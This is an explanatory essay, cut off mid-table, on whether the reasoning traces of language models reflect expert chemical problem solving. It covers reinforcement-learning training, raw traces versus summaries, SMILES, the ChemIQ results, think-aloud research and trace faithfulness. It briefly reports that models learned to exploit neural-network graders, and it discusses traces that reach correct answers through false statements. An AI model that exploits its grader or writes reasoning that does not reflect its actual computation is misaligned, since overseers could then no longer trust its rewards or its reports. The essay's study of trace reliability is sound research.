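# Do the reasoning traces of language models show expert problem solving in chemistry, and can they be trusted?

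## Reasoning traces and the chemistry needed to read them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar definition. Developers usually make such models by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. On a chemistry problem, the trace often resembles a chemist's working notes, with a candidate structure, an objection to it, a recount of the atoms and then another candidate.

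Models that write reasoning traces have scored much higher on chemistry questions than ordinary models. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) tested several models on ChemIQ, a set of 816 questions about organic molecules, without giving them chemistry software. The reasoning models answered 50–57% of the questions correctly at their highest settings, and the ordinary models 3–7%. The researchers also saw evidence in each type of task that the reasoning "mirrors that of a human chemist", but this doesn't establish whether a chemist could rely on a trace. Chemistry is a good field for testing that, because many statements in a trace are about a particular molecule and software can check them.

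### How the text comes about

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a few characters. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model cannot delete earlier tokens, so if it writes a wrong atom count, that count stays in the input for every later token, and the model can only write a correction after it.

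A model generates each token with one pass through the network, which is a fixed amount of computation. A model that has to answer at once must fit a hard problem into very few passes. A model that writes a trace first can use thousands of passes, and it has its earlier partial results as input. Whether the answer depends on those results has to be tested. Even counting gets easier this way. When Runcie and colleagues asked for the number of carbon atoms in a molecule, GPT-4o, an ordinary model, was right 4% of the time, while the reasoning model o3-mini was right between 70% and 92% of the time.

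DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the clearest public account of how a model learns to write reasoning traces. The Chinese company started with an ordinary language model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. It instructed the model only to write a reasoning process followed by an answer, each between markers. A rule-based program scored every output on whether the final answer was correct and the markers were in place. No grader checked the reasoning steps. The company avoided using neural networks as graders because it had seen models learn to exploit them.

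The scores enter the training as follows. For each question the model produces a group of outputs, 16 in this case, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_{16}$. Each output then gets an "advantage", its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Suppose that all 16 outputs have the right format and four have the right answer, which earns them one extra point. Those four then have an advantage of about 1.7, and the other twelve about −0.6. The advantage applies to the whole output, so if one of the four successful traces contains a false statement that happened to do no harm, training reinforces that statement too. When only the answer is rewarded, any trace that leads to the right answer equally often receives the same reward on average.

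The first model from this procedure, R1-Zero, produced traces that grew longer during training and came to include checks and changes of approach that nobody had taught it. But the traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the company therefore collected thousands of example traces in a conversational, human-like style. It also added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, although this slightly lowered performance. R1's traces are therefore pleasant to read partly because the company trained the model to make them readable.

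Narayanan and colleagues, at the research organisation FutureHouse, used a similar method to train ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters. They multiplied the format and answer scores instead of adding them, so a correct answer in the wrong format received no reward. For most of this training, too, the reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning steps.

### Raw traces and trace summaries

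A raw trace is the reasoning text that a model generates, token by token. A trace summary is a shorter version that a company shows in its place, and it is what most people have read when they think they have read a model's reasoning.

As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw reasoning text of their main models. OpenAI tells developers that it does not expose raw reasoning tokens, but it offers a summary on request. Its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gave safety as the reason for withholding them in two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summaries, and the newer Claude models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. Google also returns only summaries for its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini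 3 series.

DeepSeek's V4 models, by contrast, return the chain of thought in a separate field beside the answer, as DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes. Raw traces are also available from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, such as ether0 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains to people who host its models how to pass the raw text on.

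Runcie and colleagues tested o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, but got raw traces only from R1. The excerpts they print from the other two are filtered summaries. A summariser can drop dead ends, tidy the order of the steps or replace clumsy wording with standard professional terms, and any of these changes would make the text look more like an expert's. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, which may well be true, but outsiders have no raw text to compare them with.

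### One molecule in letters

A molecule consists of atoms and the bonds between them. In ordinary organic compounds carbon forms four bonds, nitrogen three, oxygen two, and hydrogen and chlorine one each. Two atoms can also share a double or triple bond, which counts as two or three. A molecule can be described as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines.

Language models need text, and the usual way to turn the graph into text is SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System). Take the string `C#CCCCl`. The first `C` is a carbon atom, and `#` stands for a triple bond to the next atom, which is also a carbon. Two more carbons follow. Where no symbol stands between two atoms, the bond is usually single. The last two characters, `Cl`, belong together and stand for one chlorine atom. SMILES normally leaves hydrogen out, and the reader adds as many hydrogens as each atom needs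 to reach its normal number of bonds:

| Atom | Bonds to other atoms in the string | Hydrogens to add |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon 1 | 3 (triple bond to carbon 2) | 1 |
| Carbon 2 | 4 (triple bond to carbon 1, single bond to carbon 3) | 0 |
| Carbon 3 | 2 (carbons 2 and 4) | 2 |
| Carbon 4 | 2 (carbon 3 and the chlorine) | 2 |
| Chlorine | 1 (carbon 4) | 0 |

The molecule therefore has four carbons, five hydrogens and one chlorine. Its molecular formula, which lists the atoms without the bonds, is C₄H₅Cl.

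Chemists also give molecules systematic names, under rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC). A chain of four carbons has the stem "but", and a triple bond between carbons has the ending "yne". Chemists number the chain from the end that gives the triple bond the lower number, so the triple bond starts at carbon 1 and the chlorine sits on carbon 4. The name is therefore 4-chlorobut-1-yne. It is easy to count the C in Cl as a fifth carbon and arrive at 5-chloropent-1-yne, which is a different real compound.

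Numbering from the other end would give 1-chlorobut-3-yne, which breaks a convention but still identifies the right molecule. Runcie and colleagues accepted such names. They ran each name through OPSIN, a program that converts systematic names into structures, and counted it as correct if the resulting structure was the intended molecule.

SMILES also has notation for the branches and rings in larger molecules. Parentheses enclose a branch. In `CC(C)O`, the middle carbon is bonded to both the carbon in parentheses and the oxygen after them. Two atoms marked with the same digit are bonded to each other, closing a ring, so `C1CCCCC1` is a ring of six carbons. Lowercase letters mark atoms in aromatic rings, such as benzene (`c1ccccc1`).

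A SMILES string can start at any atom and take any route through the molecular graph, so most molecules have many valid strings. For example, `ClCCC#C` is 4-chlorobut-1-yne written from the chlorine end, and `C(CCl)C#C` is the same molecule written from carbon 3. A chemistry program can rank the atoms by fixed rules so that it always produces the same string for a molecule, called the canonical SMILES, though other programs may use different rules. If the program instead picks the starting atom and route at random, the result is a randomized SMILES.

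The choice of string should make no difference to anyone who reads the molecule's graph, but it made a large difference to o3-mini. Runcie and colleagues marked two positions in a molecule and asked for the number of bonds on the shortest path between them. At its highest setting, o3-mini answered 89% correctly from canonical strings. With randomized strings, performance fell by roughly 40% across all its settings. The canonical strings always began at one of the marked positions, so a model could often infer the distance from where the other mark appeared in the text. The researchers suspect that the models use such shortcuts instead of fully reading the molecule.

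### What a formula and a spectrum reveal

Traces about unknown structures often begin with a sum. A carbon chain with only single bonds and no rings carries the largest possible number of hydrogens, two per carbon plus two. Every ring costs two hydrogens, and so does every additional bond between two atoms. The number of rings and additional bonds is the degree of unsaturation:

$$\text{DoU} = \frac{2C + 2 + N - H - X}{2}$$

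Here $C$, $N$ and $H$ count the carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen atoms, and $X$ counts the halogens, such as chlorine. Oxygen isn't in the formula because it forms two bonds, so it can be added within a chain without changing the number of hydrogens. For C₄H₅Cl the formula gives (8 + 2 + 0 − 5 − 1)/2 = 2, and the triple bond accounts for both because it has two more bonds than a single bond.

One summary in ChemIQ, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, gives 12 degrees of unsaturation for the formula C₁₉H₁₉N₃O₃. This is correct, since (38 + 2 + 3 − 19)/2 = 12. It also matches the structure that the model went on to identify correctly, which has three rings, six double bonds in its two benzene rings and three carbon–oxygen double bonds.

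A functional group is a small set of bonded atoms that behaves in much the same way in any molecule that contains it. In an amide, written `C(=O)N`, a carbon has a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to nitrogen. A carboxylic acid has a second oxygen in place of the nitrogen, and that oxygen carries a hydrogen. Chemists describe molecules largely in terms of these groups, and reasoning traces contain the same kind of description.

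Evidence for an unknown structure often comes from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). In a strong magnetic field, some atomic nuclei absorb radio waves at a frequency that depends slightly on the electrons around them. Chemists call the position of a signal its chemical shift and give it in parts per million. Proton NMR (a hydrogen nucleus is a proton) shows which kinds of hydrogen are present. The area of a signal is proportional to the number of hydrogens that produce it, and how the signal splits into lines depends on the hydrogens nearby. 4-chlorobut-1-yne should give three signals with areas in the ratio 1:2:2. The hydrogens beside the chlorine have the highest shift because chlorine draws electrons away from them.

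Carbon NMR shows the different kinds of carbon, four in this case. For larger molecules, chemists add two-dimensional experiments, which connect signals. COSY links hydrogens on neighbouring atoms, HSQC links a hydrogen to the carbon that carries it, and HMBC links a hydrogen to carbons two or three bonds away. Working out a molecule's structure from such data is called structure elucidation. ChemIQ's structure elucidation questions provide simulated spectra and the molecular formula, and the answer must be a SMILES string.

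### Checking a statement against the molecule

Searching a molecule's SMILES string for `C(=O)N` would be a poor way to check a claim in a trace that the molecule has an amide group. The string `CNC(C)=O` describes a molecule with an amide but doesn't contain that sequence, because the nitrogen is written before the carbonyl carbon.

RDKit, a widely used open-source chemistry program, compares graphs instead. It first builds the molecule's graph from the SMILES string, working out the missing hydrogens. It reports an error if the string is invalid, for example because a ring never closes. The user supplies the functional group as a second, smaller graph written in SMARTS, a pattern notation that extends SMILES. RDKit then searches the larger graph for a part that matches the pattern atom for atom and bond for bond. In `CNC(C)=O` it finds the amide. In `C#CCCCl` it finds a triple bond between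 carbons but no amide, since the molecule has no nitrogen.

The result is reliable only if the pattern is correct. A pattern for carboxylic acids that specifies a carbon with two oxygens but omits the hydrogen will also match esters, which have a carbon in the hydrogen's place. The checker also has to know which molecule a statement describes. A trace may mention an amide in the starting material, in the product or in a candidate that is later rejected, and the same statement can be true of one and false of another. Many statements can't be tested this way, such as the claim that a certain signal "suggests" a certain fragment.

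Narayanan and colleagues used RDKit in this way to score answers during training. In one type of problem, ether0 had to propose a molecule with a given molecular formula and up to three given functional groups, and software checked the answer for both. The same test works on a sentence in a trace once someone has extracted the claim and the molecule it refers to.

### Plausible, grounded, faithful

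Suppose a model is asked to name `C#CCCCl`. In its trace, the model counts five carbons, places the triple bond at one end and the chlorine at the other, and concludes that the compound is 5-chloropent-1-yne. A trace is plausible if it convinces a knowledgeable reader, and this one would probably read like an expert's work to someone in a hurry. A statement in a trace is grounded if it is true of the molecule. The carbon count is not grounded, because the molecule has four carbons. A trace is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer. This one may be faithful despite the error, because the miscount may be exactly what led to the wrong name.

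A second model counts four carbons, applies the numbering rule and gives the right name. Its trace is plausible, and every statement in it is grounded. But this string may have appeared next to its name many times in the training data, and the model might have given the same answer if the derivation had been removed or replaced with a wrong one. A chemist can judge whether the trace is plausible and use RDKit to check many of the facts, but neither check shows whether the derivation affected the answer. Finding out requires experiments on the model, such as changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

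## What expert problem solving in chemistry is, and how it is observed

People who say a trace reads like a chemist's work are comparing it with some idea of how chemists think. Psychologists have tried to make such ideas precise by giving experts and beginners the same problems and recording where they differ. One classic study did this in physics, and chemistry education researchers later adapted its method.

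### Sorting problems by principle

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students, as experts, and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without pencil or paper. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, and made nearly the same piles again on a second attempt. But the undergraduates grouped problems that featured the same objects, such as rotating disks or blocks on a slope, while the doctoral students grouped problems that fell under the same law, such as the conservation of energy, even where the situations looked nothing alike.

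To test this reading, the researchers assembled 20 more problems, in which problems with the same objects required different physical laws. One pair was identical except for the question at the end. A novice sorted the problems by object, and a physics professor sorted them by law with one exception. A fourth-year student used both, making groups such as force problems that involve springs.

These last results come from one person at each level, and the first study had only eight people in each group. Mason and Singh ran a similar task in three classes in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, and their findings contrasted with the original ones. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, they describe sorting by principle as one of several proxy predictors of expertise, which seems about the right weight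 to give it.

Chi and colleagues also listened to two physicists and two good students as they decided on an approach to each problem. One physicist named her first candidate principle after reading, on average, only 20% of the text. In one problem, a block of mass $M$ falls from a height $X$ onto a spring with spring constant $k$. The words "dropped" and "height X" suggested energy conservation to her. She then read on for what that principle requires, a definite start and end and no friction, and found both. If $d$ is the maximum compression of the spring, her approach leads to:

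$$Mg(X + d) = \tfrac{1}{2}kd^2$$

A student working on the same problem thought of one equation for gravity and another for springs, noticed that both contained a force, and set the forces equal. That gives $d = Mg/k$, which is how far the spring compresses when the block rests on it. The true maximum compression is always more than twice as large.

The student hadn't overlooked anything in the text. In a separate test, eight experts and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty. Both groups circled largely the same words, but the experts inferred more from them. A trace that picks out the right details of a problem is therefore weak evidence of expertise.

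### Moving between representations

Chemists can't see the molecules they work on, so much of their skill lies in handling the drawings, formulas, equations and spectra that represent them. Kozma and Russell call this representational competence in *Students Becoming Chemists*. They had measured part of it in 1997 with 11 experts, including five doctoral students and five industrial chemists, and 10 or 11 beginners (later accounts differ on the number of beginners).

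Kozma's *Material and Social Affordances of Multiple Representations for Science Understanding* describes two tasks from that study. In the first, participants sorted 14 displays (equations, graphs, animations of molecules and videos of experiments) into piles. The experts' piles combined three or four types of display under headings such as "gas law". The students' piles contained one or two types, and sometimes the heading was just the type of display.

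In the second task, participants had to turn one form into another, for example a video of a reaction into an equation. The experts did better, particularly when they had to put a display into words. An expert might write "Heating shifts the equilibrium shown by color change", while a student would write that heating made the colour darker, which is true but doesn't mention the equilibrium.

Kozma and Russell report that the experts did only slightly better than the beginners when participants chose from ready-made answers, because surface features could guide the choice. The experts did much better when participants had to draw the graph or write the equation themselves. A multiple-choice test could therefore miss much of the difference between a chemist and a beginner.

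Kozma's group also spent 64 hours watching chemists in two laboratories. Once, a doctoral student wanted to know whether he had made the intended compound. His supervisor suspected a mixture of two isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. The student argued from particular peaks in the NMR spectrum that only one was present. The supervisor drew the structure the student had in mind and asked where each group of atoms should show up. They looked up one position in a reference book and compared the sizes of several peaks, and the supervisor agreed that there was only one isomer. Students in an organic chemistry course, by contrast, hardly mentioned molecules during their experiments and talked mostly about equipment and whether the product was dry.

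### Reading spectra

Cartrette and Bodner (2010) studied graduate students and faculty members on problems that combined proton NMR with infrared spectra, which show what kinds of bond a molecule contains. The successful solvers often had more experience with complex spectra, and they used a consistent approach from problem to problem. They were also more flexible about the "N + 1 rule", under which a hydrogen with N hydrogens on neighbouring atoms gives a signal with N + 1 lines. The rule works when all the neighbours affect the signal equally. In vinyl acetate (`C=COC(C)=O`), the hydrogen on the carbon beside the oxygen has two such neighbours, but they affect it with different strengths. Its signal therefore has four lines, and someone who applies the rule mechanically would expect three and may reject the right structure.

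Unsuccessful solvers tend to combine invalid chemical assumptions with mental shortcuts. *Reasonable reasoning* (2010) reports something similar for organic chemistry problems with several relevant variables. Students reasoned from rules in about a third of their attempts, but mostly failed because they left out some of the variables. When they remembered a similar case, they tended to distort the problem to fit it instead of adapting the case.

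Solvers can easily go wrong with spectra by overlooking some of the data, because a wrong structure can fit most of it. For example, 4-chlorobut-1-yne, 3-chlorobut-1-yne and 1-chlorobut-2-yne all have the formula C₄H₅Cl, two degrees of unsaturation and one triple bond, so a solver who checks only those facts can't choose between them. The areas of the proton NMR signals distinguish them. The ratio should be 1:2:2 for the first compound, 1:1:3 for the second and 2:3 for the third.

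This research suggests five marks of expertise to look for in any solver, human or not. The evidence for the early use of constraints comes mainly from the physicists, and the evidence for the other marks comes mostly from small samples.

| Mark of expertise | How to test for it in chemistry |
|---|---|
| Grouping by principle | Pose problems that look alike but need different methods, and problems that look different but need the same one |
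| Translation that preserves meaning | Have the solver write a name or a SMILES string, and let software compare the two molecular graphs |
| Early use of constraints | See whether the solver works out what the formula allows before proposing structures, and whether the proposals respect it |
| Checking against all the data | Include a tempting wrong structure that conflicts with only one measurement |
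| A characteristic pattern of errors | Give chemists the same problems, and compare which ones they miss and what wrong answers they give |

The table includes errors because experts and novices make different kinds. The doctoral student who sorted the 20 physics problems put four of them under a law that the researchers had not assigned to them, but he was still sorting by laws, whereas the novice's mistakes came from sorting by objects.

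### Four levels of resemblance

A solver can resemble an expert in wording, order of steps, strategy or errors, but a resemblance in one of these does not guarantee a resemblance in the others.

One of the novices studied by Chi and colleagues used some of the same terms as an expert but did not organize his knowledge in the same way. He and an expert each had three minutes to say everything they knew about inclined-plane problems. The expert began with Newton's laws and energy conservation and said when each applies. The novice talked about the angle, the mass of the block and the friction, and mentioned energy conservation only at the very end, without offering it as a way to solve anything. In the sorting task, he had given one pile a label that a physicist might use, "Conservation of Energy". Both problems in the pile mentioned energy in their story, but the main principle in each was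 the conservation of momentum.

A solver can also write the steps in the right order without using the strategy. Suppose a student has learned a routine for identifying unknown compounds: calculate the degree of unsaturation, list the functional groups, assign the NMR signals, and draw the structure. She writes down every step in that order, but she recognised at the start that the spectrum was similar to one from last week's class, and she draws that compound without having used her calculation to rule out any others. One could test this by giving her a formula that conflicts with the remembered compound and seeing whether she notices.

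A conventional computer program can use a chemist's strategy without making a chemist's errors. The program lists every structure that a formula allows and discards those that conflict with the spectra. Eliminating candidates this way is a large part of what a chemist does, but the program would never miscount hydrogens, as a tired chemist might. It might instead discard the correct structure because one predicted signal was slightly off, a discrepancy that a chemist would ignore. Language models also make errors of their own. For example, o3-mini has trouble with randomized SMILES strings, which wouldn't affect a chemist who draws the molecule first.

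Even when two solvers make the same error, they may not have used the same strategy. Both might misname `C#CCCCl` as 5-chloropent-1-yne, one by miscounting the carbons and the other by recalling the wrong name. A shared strategy becomes likely only when their errors match across many problems.

### When people's reports count as evidence

Much of this research relies on think-aloud protocols, which are records of what people say while they solve a problem. Psychologists long distrusted them as a form of introspection. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defended their use with a theory of how people produce verbal reports. They treated what a person says as behaviour to be explained, like a response time or an eye movement, and did not assume that it accurately describes the person's thinking.

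According to their theory, people can report what they are currently attending to, which they hold in a short-term memory with room for perhaps four familiar items. For example, someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head may briefly hold the intermediate product 315 there and can report it, but someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves the 7 directly and can't report how. With long practice, people come to do more steps the way they do that addition, and their reports of those steps become sketchy.

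How talking aloud affects people's thinking also depends on what the researcher asks them to say. If they only speak thoughts that are already in words, talking should change nothing. If they have to describe something such as a mental picture, they should slow down but go through largely the same steps. If they have to explain themselves or give reasons, they must attend to things they would otherwise have ignored, which may change their thinking.

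Ericsson and Simon tested these predictions against published experiments. In one, 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell pairs of letters apart by features such as size and colour, and 20 worked in silence. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, although the talkers took around 50% longer. In another, seven people who talked while searching for proofs in logic explored essentially the same paths as 64 who did not. Giving reasons had a larger effect. People who had to justify each move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, found shorter solutions and later did better on a harder version.

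In one awkward result, people who talked while solving a sliding-tile puzzle made more moves than a silent group on the first several problems, and the silent group seemed to plan further ahead. The two groups also entered their moves differently, so the experiment can't settle whether talking caused the difference. More generally, comparisons of this kind show whether talking changes what people do, but other evidence is needed to show that their words describe what they were thinking.

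Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had given the best-known reason to doubt people's reports of their own thinking. As Ericsson and Simon summarise their work, people who explained their behaviour afterwards identified the real influences on it no more accurately than outside observers did. In one experiment, people had to say how they would have reacted to a story if certain passages had been missing. Ericsson and Simon replied that such questions require information that was never in short-term memory, so people can only infer an answer, perhaps from general ideas about how the task should be done. Reports are more reliable when people make them while working on a particular problem and are not asked leading questions.

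This reply seems right, but it leaves much of what chemists report unsupported. It supports remarks like "now I'm trying an amide here", but gives little support to "I rejected the amide because of the signal at 170" if the chemist adds the reason only when asked. By 1993, Ericsson and Simon could describe both concurrent and retrospective reports as generally accepted sources of data in *Protocol Analysis*. Jäkel and Schreiber go further in *Introspection in Problem Solving*, arguing that the field would benefit from embracing introspection. Other researchers add a record that doesn't depend on words. In *Developing Expertise in 1H NMR Spectral Interpretation* (2020), researchers measured the eye movements of 18 undergraduates and seven doctoral students as they judged the outcome of syntheses from spectra. Such measurements can show that someone looked at a signal they never mentioned.

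### Which conditions a model could meet

A raw reasoning trace appears to meet the condition about timing because it comes before the answer, but a trace summary doesn't meet it. When a second model writes the summary, the summary is not a self-report and is more like the accounts of Nisbett and Wilson's observers. Developers can also meet the condition about leading questions by giving a model a problem without asking it to justify each step.

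Models also have a rough counterpart to an expert's automated steps. A model produces no intermediate text for what it works out within a single pass through the network, much as a person adding 3 and 4 has no steps to report. We should therefore expect gaps in a trace, and a short trace isn't necessarily a bad one. An experienced spectroscopist may also say little about the steps she does best. A long trace that spells out every elementary step may be closer to a textbook solution than to an expert's think-aloud protocol.

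Think-aloud studies require that talking leave the thinking unchanged, but this condition can't apply in the same form to a model's reasoning trace. A person who thinks aloud could have solved the problem in silence, and the record of what they say is a by-product. A trace is also input for whatever the model writes next. In that respect it is more like a chemist's scratch paper, which can be essential to a calculation without recording why the chemist chose that calculation.

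Language models also have no known counterpart to the short-term memory on which Ericsson and Simon's theory rests. Ericsson and Simon could argue that people say what they are attending to because speech and thought draw on the same small store. In language models, the component called attention weights earlier tokens, which does not guarantee that the important parts of the computation are put into words. A report may also come from general knowledge of how one ought to do the task. Ericsson and Simon worried about this in people, and it is harder to exclude in a model that has learned from many written solutions.

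Their demand for other evidence carries over best to language models. A psychologist can't take a chemist back to the moment before she rejected a structure, change one of her thoughts and see whether she reaches the same answer. Researchers can do something close to this with a model, as many times as they like, if they can edit its raw trace.

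## The evidence that model traces read like a chemist's

Researchers who call traces chemist-like mostly base that view on reading them. Runcie and colleagues made the claim for every type of task in ChemIQ and published enough data for others to check the excerpts they relied on. Two other groups have compared models directly with people, one by looking at the wrong answers both gave and the other by using expert ratings.

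### ChemIQ's questions and scores

A program generated ChemIQ's questions, most of them from a collection of drug-like molecules, so the researchers can make new ones if models improve or old questions end up in training data. Every question requires a written answer, because a solver can often rule out wrong multiple-choice options without understanding the molecule. On ChemBench, an older benchmark that is about 93% multiple choice, GPT-4o scored 61% and the reasoning model o1 scored 64%. ChemIQ separates reasoning models from ordinary ones much more clearly. Kozma and Russell had seen the same weakness in ready-made answers when they tested people.

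The questions fall into eight categories. In atom mapping, the model gets two SMILES strings for the same molecule and must match the atoms in one to the atoms in the other. In Free-Wilson analysis, it gets seven related molecules with invented scores and must work out the score of an eighth. The other categories are counting carbons, counting rings, finding the shortest path between two atoms, naming molecules, predicting the product of a reaction and structure elucidation. The table splits the last category by molecule size and combines the results for canonical and randomized strings.

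| Task | Questions | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon counting | 50 | 4% | 92% | 82% | 90% |
| Ring counting | 48 | 46% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| Shortest path | 108 | 8% | 72% | 63% | 59% |
| Atom mapping | 184 | 0% | 56% | 46% | 54% |
| SMILES to IUPAC name | 200 | 0% | 29% | 39% | 20% |
| Free-Wilson analysis | 40 | 8% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
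| Reaction products | 90 | 12% | 60% | 56% | 46% |
| Structure elucidation, small molecules | 46 | 20% | 74% | 85% | 76% |
| Structure elucidation, larger molecules with 2D NMR | 50 | 0% | 6% | 20% | 4% |
| All questions | 816 | 7% | 57% | 56% | 50% |

The models were nearly perfect on the Free-Wilson questions, which are mostly algebra. They did worst on the larger NMR problems, which are probably the closest to a working chemist's task. Some scores depend on things other than chemistry. DeepSeek R1 scored 50%, but it would have scored 24% if the researchers had not written a program to extract answers it gave in the wrong format. At its highest setting, o3-mini returned nothing for nine of the 50 larger NMR problems, even after repeated attempts.

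GPT-4o and o3-mini differ in more than the length of their traces, so the gap between them doesn't show what the traces contribute. Gemini 2.5 Pro allows a cleaner comparison because the researchers could run the same model with different token budgets:

| Token budget | Average tokens written | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 219 | 12.6% |
| 1,024 | 905 | 19.0% |
| 2,048 | 1,886 | 25.7% |
| 4,096 | 4,536 | 37.9% |
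| 8,192 | 12,009 | 54.8% |
| 24,576 | 12,906 | 55.5% |
| 32,768 | 13,283 | 55.5% |

The model's score stops rising at about the point where its traces stop getting longer, so we can't tell from these runs whether still longer traces would help. The runs do show that the model needs the extra tokens. But the score could rise in the same way if the tokens helped mainly by giving the model more computation, regardless of the chemistry written in them.

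These figures come from the July 2025 version of the paper, which added models and improved the NMR questions. GPT-5 raised the best score to 70.2% soon afterwards, according to *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*, a Blopig post by ChemIQ's first author. GPT-5 made only one mistake in the 108 shortest-path questions, so it had almost none of o3-mini's difficulty with randomized strings in that task. But it solved only three of the 50 larger NMR problems, the same number as o3-mini, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved ten. A model can evidently get much better at reading molecular graphs without getting better at working out structures from spectra.

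*How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation* (Kamber, 2026), a more recent test by one of Anthropic's own chemists, compares Claude Opus 4.7 with two commercial programs, ChemDraw and MestReNova. Anthropic introduces it in *Making Claude a chemist* (2026). According to Blockchain News, the test used 20 compounds for predicting spectra and 15 for structure elucidation, and left out 2D NMR. It therefore can't show how Claude would do on problems like the larger ones in ChemIQ.

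### One structure from its spectra

The most impressive excerpt in the ChemIQ paper is Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary for C₁₉H₁₉N₃O₃, the largest molecule the model identified from 2D NMR. Solving the problem first helps in judging how closely the summary resembles a chemist's work.

The formula gives 12 degrees of unsaturation. The areas of the proton signals add up to 18 hydrogens, one fewer than the formula requires. The missing hydrogen is probably bonded to a nitrogen or an oxygen, where hydrogens often give no usable signal.

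The COSY data then show which fragments most of the other hydrogens belong to. Four aromatic hydrogens form an unbroken chain of neighbours, so they belong to a benzene ring with substituents at two adjacent positions. Five more belong to a phenyl group, which is a benzene ring with a single substituent. The other fragments are a propyl chain (three carbons in a row) and a CH₂ group at 4.66 ppm with no neighbours. The carbon spectrum has three signals above 150 ppm that fit carbonyl groups (carbon–oxygen double bonds). The two benzene rings account for eight degrees of unsaturation and the three carbonyl groups for three, which leaves one for another ring.

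The HMBC data show how to build that ring:

- The propyl hydrogens at 3.85 ppm have links to the carbonyl carbons at 161.4 and 152.5 ppm. This fits a propyl chain on a nitrogen that sits between those two carbons.
- An aromatic hydrogen at 7.63 ppm also has a link to the carbon at 161.4, which must therefore bond to the benzene ring with two substituents.
- The isolated CH₂ group has links to the carbonyl carbon at 152.5, to a carbon of that same benzene ring at 140.5 and to the third carbonyl carbon at 169.1. This fits a CH₂ group on a second nitrogen, which joins the carbon at 152.5 back to the benzene ring.

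With the new ring closed, the third carbonyl group, the last nitrogen, the missing hydrogen and the phenyl group are left over. They fit together as an amide, CH₂–C(=O)–NH–phenyl. The reverse order, CH₂–NH–C(=O)–phenyl, would use the same atoms, but the phenyl hydrogens should then have an HMBC link to the carbon at 169.1, and they have none. The answer is `CCCN1C(=O)c2ccccc2N(CC(=O)Nc3ccccc3)C1=O`.

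Here is how the printed parts of Gemini's summary compare with that procedure:

| Step | Gemini's summary |
|---|---|
| Calculate the degree of unsaturation | Gives 12, which is correct |
| Compare the number of hydrogens in the spectrum with the formula | Absent |
| Identify the fragments | Lists both benzene rings, the propyl chain and the CH₂ group |
| Infer an additional ring | Suggests three types of ring, one of which is part of the answer |
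| Use the HMBC links of the CH₂ group | Gives all three correctly and calls the group the key to the problem |
| Use the other HMBC links to close the ring | "After a lot of trial and error" |
| Attach the phenyl group | Places it on a nitrogen, without a reason |
| Write the name | Correct |
| Write the SMILES string | Gives a string that differs from the final answer |

The summary covers the early steps well, and it gives the name and the string in the order a chemist might. The hard part of the problem is choosing among the many ways the fragments can fit together. For that step, the only detail in the summary is that the model looked at the HMBC data and tried to work out the connections. Runcie and colleagues list "combines substructures using the HMBC" among the things the model does, but the excerpt doesn't show how it combined them.

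The SMILES string in the summary, as the paper prints it, is also invalid. It contains the ring digits 1 and 2 three times each, and ring digits have to come in pairs, so a chemistry program would reject it. Yet the model's final answer was valid and correct. The raw trace may well contain both the missing assembly and the corrected string, since the excerpt has only a few hundred words and Gemini wrote about 25,000 tokens per question at this setting on the larger NMR problems.

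### Right answers with wrong statements

Other excerpts contain false statements about the molecules, even where the answer is right. For one carbon-counting question, o3-mini received this string:

`C(C)Oc1ccc(cc1Cl)-c1nn(cc1C=C(C#N)C(NCC)=O)-c1ccccc1`

The first three atoms are an ethoxy group, CH₃–CH₂–O. The model's summary includes CH₂–CH₃ as an option but ends with CH(CH₃) attached to oxygen, which would leave one carbon with only three bonds. The model also labels the ring with two nitrogens "likely a triazole", although a triazole has three, and later lists pyrazole, the correct answer, as a possibility. It then counts 2 + 6 carbons for the first part, 3 + 6 for the middle and 6 for the last ring, for a total of 23. The total is correct because both versions of the first group contain two carbons, but the description of the molecule would mislead a chemist who relied on it.

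A Free-Wilson excerpt contains an error that matters more. Each molecule in the question has a halogen at three positions, X, Y and Z. Its score is the sum of three hidden numbers, one for each halogen at its position. Five of the seven molecules are enough to find the mistake:

| X | Y | Z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Br | Br | F | 478 |
| Br | F | Cl | 279 |
| F | Br | Cl | 634 |
| F | F | Br | 539 |
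| Br | Br | Br | 522 |

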